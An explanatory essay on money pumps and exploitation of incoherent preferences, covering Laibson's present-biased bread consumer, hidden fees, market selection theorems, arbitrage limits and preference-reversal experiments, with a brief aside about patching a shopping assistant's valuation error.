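The developer of the gym assistant could add a rule requiring it to compare any new membership with the original one. The rule would save the $52 but wouldn't fix whatever made the assistant misjudge the morning classes, so the assistant might make the same mistake with a phone contract.

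Suppose, with invented figures, that the fault costs the assistant's users a combined $5,200 a year on gyms. It also costs them $10 a year on each of 30 other kinds of purchase, which rarely come up. A rule for gyms would cost the developer $100, and making the assistant value things consistently everywhere would cost $3,000. Without the gym rule, full consistency would save users $5,500 a year and pay for itself in under seven months. But once the developer has added the rule, full consistency would save only another $300 a year and take ten years to pay for itself.

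Patching works less well if sellers start looking for the agent's other faults. The developer might need a new rule for phone contracts, then another for insurance, and 30 such rules would cost as much as fixing the underlying problem. Users would also lose money on each fault before the developer found out about it. Narrow patches therefore work best against traps that arise by chance and stay the same.

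A broader rule might do better, such as never paying to get back something one has given up. This would stop Omohundro's driver from completing the circle and would limit what the dean could charge the candidate. But it would also stop an agent from paying to fly to Paris and then paying to fly home, which, as Grace points out, people happily do.

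## How competition among traders can prevent exploitation

An agent may not need patches or coherent preferences if several traders compete for its business. In the lecture slides *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) imagines someone who thinks that eating an apple will save their life and would pay $10 million for one. The mistake costs them nothing, because everybody pays the same market price for apples. But if they think that only one farm's apples will save them, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge as much as they are willing to pay.

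Laibson, an economist at Harvard, notes two ways economists use money pumps to rule out some tastes and beliefs. Some argue that people who can be pumped will go bankrupt and stop mattering to the economy. Others argue that we rarely see anyone being pumped, so few people can have preferences that allow it. Both arguments are weaker if competition lets such people keep their money.

### Three days of bread

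Laibson's main example is a consumer whose preferences change from day to day. We can think of the consumption as loaves of bread on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, with c₁, c₂ and c₃ standing for the amounts. On Monday the consumer's utility is

U₁ = ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra loaf on a given day adds less than the one before. On Tuesday it is

U₂ = ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃,

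and on Wednesday it is just ln c₃. The consumer always counts today in full and later days at half, which economists call present bias. On Monday, Tuesday's bread and Wednesday's bread therefore matter equally, but by Tuesday, Tuesday's matters twice as much. The consumer is also naive, and believes on Monday that the two days will still matter equally on Tuesday.

The consumer starts with (3, 2, 1), meaning three loaves for Monday, two for Tuesday and one for Wednesday. Each day a single trader makes an offer that the consumer can take or leave:

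1. On Monday, the trader offers (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) in exchange for (3, 2, 1). By Monday's utility, what the consumer has is worth ln 3 + ½(ln 2 + ln 1) = 1.445. The offer is worth the same, so the consumer accepts. (A few extra crumbs would make the offer strictly better.) It contains only 5.83 loaves, so the trader keeps 0.17.
2. The consumer eats 2.91 loaves. On Tuesday, a trader offers (1.84, 0.92) for the remaining (1.46, 1.46). By Tuesday's utility both are worth 0.564, so the consumer accepts again, and this trader keeps 0.16.

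The consumer ends up with (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), which is less bread on every day than they started with. The traders have taken a third of a loaf out of six, or about 5.6%. Economists call this a Dutch book, although it is a series of trades rather than bets.

A sophisticated consumer with the same preferences would refuse the first offer. They would foresee Tuesday's trade leaving them with (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), which is worth only 1.330 on Monday. However much bread is left after Monday, the consumer will eat twice as much on Tuesday as on Wednesday. Of all the bundles with that ratio that are worth at least 1.445 on Monday, (3, 2, 1) uses the least bread, so the trader can't profit from any offer the consumer would accept.

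### What rival traders do

Other traders can also bid for the naive consumer's business. If the first trader charges 0.17 of a loaf for the Monday exchange, a rival can offer it for 0.10, and another for 0.05. Eventually no trader makes a profit, and the consumer can swap a loaf on any day for a loaf on any other. With six loaves to divide at those prices, the consumer's favourite plan on Monday is to eat three that day and 1.5 on each of the next two days. On Tuesday they have three loaves left, but they now prefer to eat two and save one.

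| | One trader each day | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After Monday's trade | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After Tuesday's trade | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

The consumer has changed their plans twice and is back where they started, without paying for it.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove this more generally. In competitive equilibrium, where buyers and sellers take prices as given and prices balance supply with demand, no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. The consumers can have any beliefs about their own future behaviour. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, set out the main assumptions:

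- Everyone knows what each day's goods will cost, and the prices don't change from one day to the next.
- On any given day, a consumer's utility is a sum of separate utilities for each day's consumption. Economists call this time separability.
- More consumption on a day is always better, but each extra unit adds less.

At fixed prices, a naive consumer who always wants more won't end up with less on some days and more on none. Every exchange swaps goods for others of equal value, so if this happened, the consumer's final goods would cost less than the ones they started with. They would have left money unspent even though they wanted more.

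Time separability matters because without it, a sophisticated consumer might leave money unspent on purpose. Laibson and Yariv give a counterexample, to which we add numbers. On Monday, an agent cares only about how much it will consume on Wednesday. On Tuesday, its utility is ln(c₁ + ½c₂ + c₃) + c₂, which doesn't split into one part for each day. It has £3, and a unit of consumption costs £2 for Tuesday and £1 for Wednesday. If it keeps the £3, it will buy one unit for Tuesday and one for Wednesday. If it throws away £1.50 on Monday, it will be poor enough on Tuesday to spend everything on Wednesday's consumption, and will get 1.5 units that day instead of one. So it throws away half its money. This counts as a Dutch book by the economists' definition, even though no trader needs to profit from the waste.

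In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that, with transaction costs, Dutch books are plausible only if agents mispredict their own behaviour. The bread example shows why. Suppose each exchange costs a tenth of a loaf for delivery. The naive consumer still makes both trades, because each looks worthwhile at the time, and ends up with (2.95, 1.9, 0.95). The sophisticated consumer knows on Monday that they would trade back on Tuesday, so they make neither trade. However hard traders compete, the naive consumer still pays for the deliveries.

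The theorem doesn't cover the candidate with the three academic posts, whose preferences form a cycle at a single moment, so no utility function can represent them. Competition would still help, because if rival deans could arrange the same contract changes, the charge would fall from $20 towards the cost of the paperwork. At $1 a change, the candidate would lose $3 a round instead of $60, but could repeat the cycle the next day.

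### Worse off without losing anything

Laibson's second example shows how little the theorem promises. The consumer has the same preferences but starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5), which is also six loaves. At one-for-one prices, the naive consumer again trades to (3, 1.5, 1.5) on Monday and to (3, 2, 1) by the end. Nobody has taken any bread, yet the consumer is worse off by the standards of every day:

| | Utility of (2.5, 2, 1.5) | Utility of (3, 2, 1) |
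|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.466 | 1.445 |
| Tuesday | 0.896 | 0.693 |
| Wednesday | 0.405 | 0 |

On Monday, the consumer expected the trade to raise their utility to 1.504, because they didn't foresee Tuesday's.

Sophistication doesn't help here. A sophisticated consumer knows that if they leave the bread alone on Monday, they will trade (2, 1.5) for (2.33, 1.17) on Tuesday. By Monday's utility, that outcome is worth only 1.417. Since they are going to overeat on Tuesday, they do better to eat another half loaf on Monday, which leads to (3, 2, 1), worth 1.445. They would do better on all three days if the market closed.

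In principle, a competing firm could sell consumers a commitment to eat what they planned. Laibson lists several obstacles. The contract would have to allow for unexpected events, and it would fail if a third party could later help the consumer undo it. An irreversible contract is also risky if the consumer is fairly likely to have made a mistake in signing it, and only a sophisticated consumer would want one.

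### Hidden fees

The theorem assumes that consumers know the prices, but firms can hide some of them. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why competitors often won't try to win customers by exposing the hidden fees.

Gabaix and Laibson imagine that a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests also spend $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost Hilton nothing. If no guest thinks about extras when booking, competition forces Hilton to advertise the room at $80. A rival chain, Transparent, charges $100 with free extras, and could warn people about Hilton's charges for them. But guests who heed the warning can still stay at Hilton and avoid the extras, for example by bringing a mobile phone or taking a taxi. If this causes them $10 of inconvenience, Hilton costs them $90, which is still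 less than Transparent's $100. So Transparent's advertising would help the guests and hurt Hilton, but wouldn't bring Transparent any business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

In their model, firms hide the price of extras if the share of naive guests is greater than the cost of avoiding the extras divided by the most a firm can charge for them. Here that is $10/$20, or one half. With no profit for the hotels, their formulas give these costs per guest:

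| Naive guests | Room | Extras | Cost to a naive guest | Cost to a guest who knows, including inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $20, hidden | $100 | $90 |
| 60% | $88 | $20, hidden | $108 | $98 |
| 40% | $90 | $10, advertised | $100 | $100 |

In the first row, the last figure is what a guest would pay after learning about the extras. If 40% of guests were naive, hidden fees would no longer subsidise the room enough to keep the other guests from going to Transparent.

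In the middle row, naive guests pay $8 more than their stay costs to provide, even though the hotel makes no profit. The money goes to guests who know about the extras, and they waste some of their gain avoiding the extras. So the absence of profit doesn't show that nobody is losing. But if all guests are equally naive, competition returns all the hidden fees to them through a cheaper room.

Hidden fees seem to survive in competitive markets. In a survey that Gabaix and Laibson cite, only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. Laibson also describes an experiment by Hossain and Morgan, who ran 80 auctions on eBay. When postage was free, the average sale brought in $7.54. When they charged $3.99 for postage, which bidders could easily overlook, the average sale brought in $10.14, including postage.

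Customers can learn to avoid fees, and Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people pay fewer bank fees the longer they stay with a bank. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new fees. Hidden fees, like fraud, also work on people with coherent preferences.

### After the contract is signed

Firms may also compete for a customer until the customer signs a contract, after which the chosen firm faces no competition. *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, by Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, uses loans to criticise what it calls the "safety-in-markets" argument. The paper appeared in a 2012 volume from Konkurrensverket, the Swedish competition authority.

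In their model, a borrower takes out a loan and repays it on two later dates. On the first date, the borrower will care less about the second than they did when signing. A lender can offer a contract with two repayment options. One is a decoy that requires quick repayment, which the borrower expects to choose. The other lets them delay, and the lender makes it just tempting enough that they will choose it instead. Competition drives lenders to make the decoy as attractive as possible.

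To see the harm, suppose the burden of repaying x thousand dollars is x²/2, and that at the first date the borrower counts the second at half. Lenders can borrow money at zero interest and make no profit. Working through the model with these invented figures gives the following, in thousands of dollars:

| | Borrows | Expects to repay | Repays | Net benefit, judged when signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
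| Sophisticated borrower | 2 | 1, then 1 | 1, then 1 | 1.0 |
| Naive borrower with a decoy | 3 | 1.73, then nothing | 1, then 2 | 0.5 |
| Slightly naive borrower who can delay only at the market interest rate | 1.8 | about 0.6, then 1.2 | 0.6, then 1.2 | about 0.9 |

The naive borrower gets half the benefit of the sophisticated one, although the lender only gets its money back. The second row applies even if the borrower underestimates their impatience only slightly, because the lender can design the decoy so that this small error makes the borrower wrongly expect to choose it. *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* reports that requiring simpler contracts, in which the cost of delay is proportional to the amount delayed, can raise the welfare of borrowers who are not too naive, as in the third row.

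Incoherent preferences may not be necessary for this kind of loss. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) model borrowers whose preferences are consistent over time but who may overestimate how patient they will be. Their model includes the fully naive borrower of other models as a limiting case. So the lender might be exploiting a bad forecast rather than incoherent preferences.

Competition for new customers doesn't always return the profits either. Suppose a bank makes $200 from each naive customer's hidden fees. In theory, rivals should bid for these customers until one pays $200 to anybody who opens an account. But as Heidhues and colleagues point out, that offer would also attract people who don't want an account and would just take the $200 and avoid the fees. These people are arbitrageurs of a sort, and if there are enough of them, banks have to offer less than $200 and so keep some of the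 hidden profits, even though they appear to compete.

Sometimes the agent's own failings create the market power, since having many providers doesn't protect a customer who never switches. In *Procrastination Markets* (2021), consumers can switch providers but tend to put it off. This can weaken competition and raise prices, and a consumer who does switch may choose an offer as bad as the previous one.

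Being tied to one firm isn't always bad for the agent, though. In *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) find that naive consumers' welfare loss from present bias vanishes as contracts get longer. This holds even when firms have the bargaining power, but it requires that firms know about the bias and can offer exclusive contracts. A firm that can lock a customer in might therefore do less damage than several firms that can undo each other's contracts, much as Laibson's commitment contract would fail if another trader could undo it.

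### Buyers who can't judge what they are buying

More sellers don't help much if buyers are bad at comparing products. Laibson describes a model in which identical firms sell to customers who misjudge each product by a random amount, and each customer buys whatever looks best. If the errors follow a bell curve, going from 10 firms to 100 cuts the markup (the gap between price and cost) by only 39%. With a million firms, the markup is still about a third of its level with 10. Firms also have no incentive to make their products easier to compare, since confusion keeps the markup high.

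A seller can do still better if customers follow a bad rule. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, consider people who ask one previous buyer of a lottery ticket how it went, and buy a ticket if that person came out ahead. Suppose a ticket costs £1 and has a 50% chance of paying £1.10. It pays 55p on average, so the seller earns an average of 45p per sale. Half the people who ask will meet a winner and buy, even as the number of losers grows.

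Rubinstein and Spiegler show that the same exploitation can happen in a market for an asset with no intrinsic value. Roughly, a person may buy the asset after meeting someone who bought it cheaply and sold it at a profit, and whoever holds it when the price drops takes the loss. Nobody needs to make the buyers a personal offer, as the dean did with the candidate. Laibson and Yariv's theorem doesn't apply to these buyers, because it assumes they know future prices, and they are only guessing them from one stranger's lucky trade.

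### Less exploitation, less pressure to change

Whether a trader can exploit an agent therefore depends on the trader's power over that agent, and a trader can have that power even when it has many competitors. The naive bread consumer loses 5.6% to a monopolist and nothing to traders who compete openly on every exchange. The hotel guest can choose among many chains, but once the guest has arrived at a Hilton, Hilton controls the price of parking.

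Where competition prevents exploitation, it also removes a reason for the agent to change. The bread consumer has lost nothing, so they may never learn that they mispredict their own behavior. If a monopolist later takes over the market, the consumer will be as easy to exploit as before.

An observer might not notice the fault either. Selden and Wei show that, at any fixed prices, a naive consumer with logarithmic utilities like these eats what someone with unchanging preferences would choose. For this consumer, those preferences are given by ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃. Anyone who maximises that with six loaves at one-for-one prices will also eat three, two and one. Only the extra trades distinguish the naive consumer, who on Monday buys half a loaf for Wednesday and on Tuesday sells it. This is a problem for the coherence argument, because an agent whose final consumption looks coherent can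 still be exploited by a monopolist.

Governments can hide incoherence in the same way. Laibson describes an economy in which some workers plan sensibly for retirement, some accept whatever savings rate their employer sets, and some spend everything they can. The government taxes them all and pays the money back as a pension, and employers choose a sensible default savings rate. Average consumption then doesn't drop at retirement, just as it wouldn't if everybody planned rationally, so an economist who looked only at the average might conclude that everybody did.

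The firm with the storage software has a similar problem. If rival brokers bid the charge down from £10 a move to £1, the firm loses only £120 a year, and the repair takes 20 months to pay off instead of two. The engineer may reasonably work on something else and leave the cycle in place.

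## Whether markets take wealth from incoherent traders

A firm that leaves its cycle in place might still lose ground to firms without one. Economists have long used this idea to defend models in which everyone behaves rationally. In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that firms survive by making profits, whatever their reasoning. Milton Friedman added in 1953 that firms whose behaviour happens to maximise profits will prosper and expand, while others tend to lose resources. Economists could then assume that firms maximise profits even if no manager tries to. Others extended the argument to investors, and it became known as the market selection hypothesis.

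Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that Alchian claimed less than Friedman. Alchian compared the market to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf."

Markets may not favour the most rational firms. Blume and Easley report a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay their owners. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain amount of cash, so a run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. Firms that keep more cash than is best for their owners have some chance of surviving for ever. If new firms are varied enough, nearly all the firms left after a long time will be ones that did not maximise expected dividends.

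### Two bettors and a coin

A simple betting market shows what an investor's survival depends on. Two bettors start with £100 each and bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin. The accurate bettor believes the chance of heads is 0.5, and the mistaken bettor believes it is 0.6. Both have logarithmic utility, so each divides their money between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they assign. After each toss, they split the pot in proportion to how much each bet on the winning side.

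| | Accurate bettor | Mistaken bettor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake on heads | £50 | £60 | £110 |
| Stake on tails | £50 | £40 | £90 |
| Wealth after heads | £90.91 | £109.09 | £200 |
| Wealth after tails | £111.11 | £88.89 | £200 |

Heads multiplies the mistaken bettor's wealth, relative to the accurate bettor's, by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. One of each multiplies it by 0.96, a fall of about 2% a round. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the mistaken bettor has 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%, of what the accurate bettor has. The mistaken bettor still has about a 14% chance of being ahead by luck after 100 rounds, which takes at least 56 heads. After 1,000 rounds, that chance is less than one in a thousand.

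Both bettors are coherent, so nobody could make a Dutch book against either of them. The mistaken bettor loses money only because their belief is wrong.

An incoherent bettor could even do better than a coherent one. Suppose a third bettor has credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.5 in tails, like the agent with the rain tickets, and bets in proportion to them. This bettor puts 6/11 of their money on heads, as would someone who believed the chance of heads was 0.545, which is closer to the truth than 0.6. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the incoherent bettor has 66% of what the accurate bettor has, about five times as much as the coherent but mistaken one. A lone bookie could still take a sure 10p from this bettor, but in this market the stakes set the prices, and a £1 ticket on heads and one on tails together always cost £1.

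Dindo's *Survival in speculative markets* (2019) uses a similar redescription more generally. He describes agents by their "effective" beliefs, which reflect how they divide consumption among possible events, and their effective patience, which reflects how they divide it over time. The relative size of these determines which agents survive.

### The survival index

Blume and Easley had shown in 1992 that if all traders save at the same rate, those who bet like the accurate bettor eventually hold all the wealth. But if nobody bets that way, the most accurate forecasters may not be the ones who prosper. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save. Among equally patient traders, he found, only those with correct expectations survive, provided that there are some. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't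 You Rich?*, extended this to a much wider class of economies. Their survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), sets out the main assumptions:

- Traders live for ever and maximise expected utility. They multiply the utility of each later period by a discount factor β, which is closer to 1 for more patient traders.
- Markets are complete, meaning that people can bet on anything that might happen.
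- The total amount of goods stays between fixed limits.

If each period's event is independent of earlier ones, as with coin tosses, then every trader has a survival index:

survival index = ln β − Σ p(s) ln [p(s)/q(s)],

where p(s) is the true probability of event s and q(s) is the probability the trader gives it. The sum is the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs. It is zero if the beliefs are exactly right and grows as they get worse. For the mistaken bettor it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204, which is the 2% lost in each round. The theorem is that if a trader's index is lower than somebody else's, that trader vanishes, in the sense that their consumption shrinks towards zero. Attitudes to risk make no difference.

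Patience can therefore make up for a false belief:

| Trader | β | Belief in heads | ln β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| Mistaken | 0.95 | 0.6 | −0.051 | 0.020 | −0.072 |
| Mistaken but patient | 0.98 | 0.6 | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.041 |

If all three trade with one another, the patient trader with the false belief ends up with almost all the wealth. The price of a £1 ticket on heads then settles near 60p.

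The traders who vanish have not necessarily lost anything by their own standards. The impatient trader wanted to consume early and did. Someone who is certain that the chance of heads is 0.6 thinks it impossible that heads will come up half the time in the long run. Blume and Easley explain that such a trader would gladly give up all their consumption in that case to have more in the cases they consider possible. When the coin turns out to be fair, they lose that consumption through a trade they wanted to make.

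Coherence does little to protect a trader. Blume and Easley prove that any rule for forecasting the next event from past ones fits some coherent set of beliefs. A gambler who always thinks tails is due after a run of heads can be coherent and will still go broke. Even when coherent traders eventually learn the truth, their share of wealth can shrink toward zero if they learn more slowly than others because they are estimating more unknown quantities. With logarithmic utility, the relative wealth of a trader who estimates one unnecessary quantity falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, or about tenfold between round 100 and round 10,000.

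### When traders can't bet against each other

The theorem can fail when markets are incomplete. In an example from the 2008 survey, two traders can save only by buying a single asset. The accurate trader knows that the asset will double in value each period, while the optimist wrongly expects it to triple. Given the preferences in the example, the accurate trader saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. Both get the same return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's grows by half every period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods.

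The accurate trader wants to bet that the asset won't triple, but this market offers no such bet. Blume and Easley give a more complicated version in which adding the missing bets would reverse the outcome.

The optimist's wealth isn't a sign of success, though. They have the same tastes as the accurate trader, but they keep cutting their consumption because they expect a return that never comes. If they knew the real return, they would save less and be better off, but they would no longer take over the market.

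This result is not isolated. Coury and a coauthor show that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, and at least some of these beliefs never converge on the truth, however patient the traders are.

### Noise traders

Economists call people who trade on mistaken beliefs or worthless information "noise traders". In 1991 Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued that overconfident noise traders could come to dominate a market. These traders underestimate risk, so they take more of it and earn higher returns on average. They argued that most of these traders eventually do badly, but a lucky few get rich enough to raise the group's share of wealth.

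Blume and Easley think the argument misuses averages. In their simplified model, each trader bets on a separate coin, and every pound on the right side becomes two. Suppose that the coins land heads 60% of the time. Accurate traders put 60% of their money on heads and overconfident ones put 80%. Leaving out what they spend, their wealth changes as follows:

| | Accurate traders | Overconfident traders |
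|---|---|---|
| After heads | × 1.2 | × 1.6 |
| After tails | × 0.8 | × 0.4 |
| Average after 100 rounds | × 50 | × 83,500 |
| After 60 heads and 40 tails | × 7.5 | × 0.0002 |

The overconfident traders have far higher average wealth, but that average depends on traders who get about 86 heads in 100 tosses, which has a chance of less than one in ten million. A group of a thousand overconfident traders will almost certainly contain nobody so lucky, and each will probably be ruined. The group thrives only if we assume it has infinitely many traders from the start. Blume and Easley are right that in any real market, with a fixed number of traders, the group's share of wealth eventually vanishes.

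Noise traders have a better chance if their mistakes offset their own caution. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) models traders who care only about their final wealth. A rational trader with logarithmic utility invests for the fastest long-run growth, and no mistaken trader with the same utility can keep up. But a more cautious rational trader accepts slower growth in exchange for safety. A moderate optimist who is equally cautious overestimates the reward for risk, so they take more of it and get closer to the fastest-growing portfolio.

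In one of the paper's examples, the economy actually grows by 12% a year, give or take 18%, and the traders are quite cautious. By the paper's formula, anyone who overestimates growth by up to 26 percentage points will survive, while the rational trader vanishes. Traders who underestimate growth, or overestimate it by more than that, vanish instead.

This result depends on assumptions that Blume and Easley exclude, such as an economy that can grow without limit. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, later studied traders who also consume along the way, share the same tastes and face complete markets. The more accurate traders then win if there is an upper limit on either the total amount of goods or the traders' relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly someone dislikes gambling a given share of their consumption. If neither has a limit, less accurate traders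 can survive.

Traders who have lost nearly everything may also keep affecting prices. In another example from the 2004 paper, a trader with very little money spends it on claims that pay mainly when a company's dividend is very low. Everyone else is poor in those cases, so they value the claims highly, and a small purchase raises the claims' price a lot. The purchase halves the price of the company's shares relative to a safe bond, however little money the trader has.

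### Traders who don't maximise expected utility

All the traders in these theorems maximise expected utility, so the theorems don't establish whether someone with cyclic preferences would vanish. Some models include traders who depart from expected utility, but usually in milder ways than having cyclic preferences.

An *ambiguity-averse* trader considers several probabilities for each event and judges every bet by the worst of them. If they think the chance of heads could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, they will pay at most 40p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads, and at most 40p for one that pays £1 on tails, so at a price of 50p they buy neither. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley describe work by Scott Condie on how such traders do against expected utility maximisers with accurate beliefs. If the total amount of goods never varies, the ambiguity-averse trader can refuse to bet and survive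 indefinitely, without affecting prices.

If the total does vary, somebody has to bear the risk, and whoever does earns a premium. An ambiguity-averse trader who refuses the risk falls behind the others. One who accepts some of it behaves like an expected utility maximiser with overly pessimistic beliefs, and vanishes for the same reason as the mistaken bettor. So the market removes this departure from expected utility, but only because the aversion works like an error about probabilities. Even this depends on the type of ambiguity aversion, since traders whose aversion falls as they get richer can survive and keep affecting prices.

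*Recursive preferences* allow a trader's dislike of risk to vary independently of their willingness to postpone consumption, whereas in the usual models one determines the other. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, gives all traders the same recursive preferences but different beliefs. For broad ranges of plausible parameter values, the traders with less accurate beliefs take over or coexist with the others forever. For other values, only one type survives, but chance determines which. In a 2011 draft, Borovička explains how traders with less accurate beliefs can survive. When people strongly dislike risk, risky assets have to offer high returns, and optimists hold them. If traders are also willing to postpone consumption, those who expect high returns on their own portfolios save more.

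Traders can also survive because they lack foresight. *Speculation and Survival in Financial Markets* (Kováč, 2005) studies an asset that pays out once, at the end, after a long series of public signals about the likely payout. Sophisticated traders foresee how prices will respond to the signals, so they bet against each other on price changes, and those with less accurate beliefs lose nearly all their wealth. Naive traders behave as if no more signals were coming. If everyone is naive and their beliefs never change, they soon have the portfolios they want and stop trading, so even those with the least accurate beliefs survive.

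### Limits of arbitrage

Betting against a mistake may be expensive or risky even when traders can do it in principle. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010) gives an example. On 2 March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold a small part of Palm, its handheld computer business, to the public, and announced that it would give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share they held. Palm closed that day at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $145, but it closed at $81.81.

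Anyone who bought Palm shares directly paid $95.06 for a share they could have got through 3Com for about $54, along with a stake in 3Com's other businesses. The same thing had two prices, much as in a Dutch book, and the discrepancy lasted about two months.

An arbitrageur could have bought one 3Com share, borrowed and sold 1.525 Palm shares, and kept the difference of $63. The Palm shares that 3Com later handed out would have repaid the loan. But arbitrageurs may have to pay a lot to borrow shares, put up collateral, and cover losses from limited capital if prices move the wrong way first. If Palm had risen to $120 while 3Com stayed the same, the arbitrageur would have lost $38 on paper for each 3Com share, and the lender might have demanded more cash. An arbitrageur who couldn't find it would have had to abandon the trade at a loss, despite being right about the prices.

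Some of the people who lose money in such markets have consistent preferences. When investors withdraw their money from a mutual fund, the fund has to sell shares quickly to raise cash, even at low prices. Gromb and Vayanos cite a study in which the shares most affected by such sales fell by an average of 7.9% relative to what one would normally expect, then regained 6.1% over the next year.

### Which rules disappear, and how fast

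Blume and Easley's 1992 approach offers the best guess about how traders with cyclic preferences would fare, because it covers any rule for saving and investing, whether or not a rational person would follow it. The rule that makes a trader's share of wealth grow fastest wins. A money pump will therefore make its victim fall behind an otherwise identical trader, but a victim who saves more can still get ahead. Suppose two traders start with equal wealth and earn the same returns. The coherent trader spends 5% of their wealth each year, while the trader with cyclic preferences spends 3% and loses another 1% to a broker's money pump. After 50 years, the trader with cyclic preferences will be about 70% richer.

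A market removes an incoherent rule only if the rule slows the growth of the trader's wealth and nothing else about the trader makes up for it.

Markets can also take a very long time to remove such traders. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models investors who misjudge how fast the economy grows. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones eventually vanish, but with realistic figures the process is "excessively slow". Even slight differences in preferences can let an irrational investor dominate instead.

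The log-utility version of Kogan and colleagues' model gives a sense of the speeds involved. If growth varies by about 15% a year, a mistaken trader's wealth relative to an accurate one's typically halves in the following times:

| Error about yearly growth | Years for relative wealth to halve |
|---|---|
| 9 percentage points | 4 |
| 4.5 percentage points | 15 |
| 2 percentage points | 78 |
| 1 percentage point | 312 |

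Halving the error makes the process four times slower. A money pump that takes 1% of a trader's wealth every year halves that wealth in 69 years, so it does about as much damage as misjudging growth by two percentage points. Few people trade for that long, and new traders with the same fault may enter the market before the old ones have lost much.

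## Losses measured in experiments, shopping records and animals

A money pump that takes 1% a year may need decades to ruin a trader, but experiments have shown that people who price bets inconsistently can change their prices after losing a few dollars in an afternoon. When nobody exploits them, they mostly keep pricing bets the same way, and their inconsistency seems to cost them little.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

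The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets like this one:

- *The safe bet:* a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- *The long shot:* a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The safe bet and the long shot are each worth about $3.95 on average. Many people would rather play the safe bet, but put a higher price on the long shot when they price the two separately. This is called a preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted it because they thought people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting down for the odds, but don't adjust far enough, which inflates the price of the long shot. A choice between two bets has no such starting point.

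In the first experiment, 173 students considered imaginary bets and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the students, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet over it. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money and had two chances to reconsider each answer, and 11 of them still reversed at least once.

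Lichtenstein and Slovic then took the game to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran it for ten weeks. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reports on 44 players who finished at least one game with their own money, including seven who worked as dealers in the city. When these players chose the safer of two favourable bets, they priced the long shot higher 81% of the time. They lost an average of $2.36 a game, while the entry fees meant that a perfect player would break even on average. Results ranged from a win of $83.50 to a loss of $82.75, so luck could easily account for the average loss.

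### Explaining the pump

After the third experiment, the experimenter interviewed the 11 students who had reversed, and described a money pump to those who wouldn't change their answers. Suppose a student prefers to play the safe bet, but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $6. The pump has three steps:

1. The experimenter sells the student the long shot for $6.
2. The student swaps it for the safe bet.
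3. The experimenter buys the safe bet for $4.

The student now has neither bet and is $2 poorer. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so once they heard about the pump. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

They may have been less exploitable than this suggests. The students had named selling prices, and someone who won't sell a bet for less than $6 may not be willing to pay $6 for it. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, asked 175 students for both kinds of price. At first, the students would sell a long shot for £5.39 on average but pay only £3.93 for it, and they would sell a safe bet for £3.49. A trader could make 44p a round from someone who had these average prices and preferred the safe bet, rather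 than £1.90, the difference between the two selling prices.

### Running the pump

Economists later studied actual trades against people whose preferences reverse, as in Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien's *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (1985). Loomes and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made people carry out the losing trades whenever their choices and prices conflicted. The participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they continued to do so with new pairs of bets.

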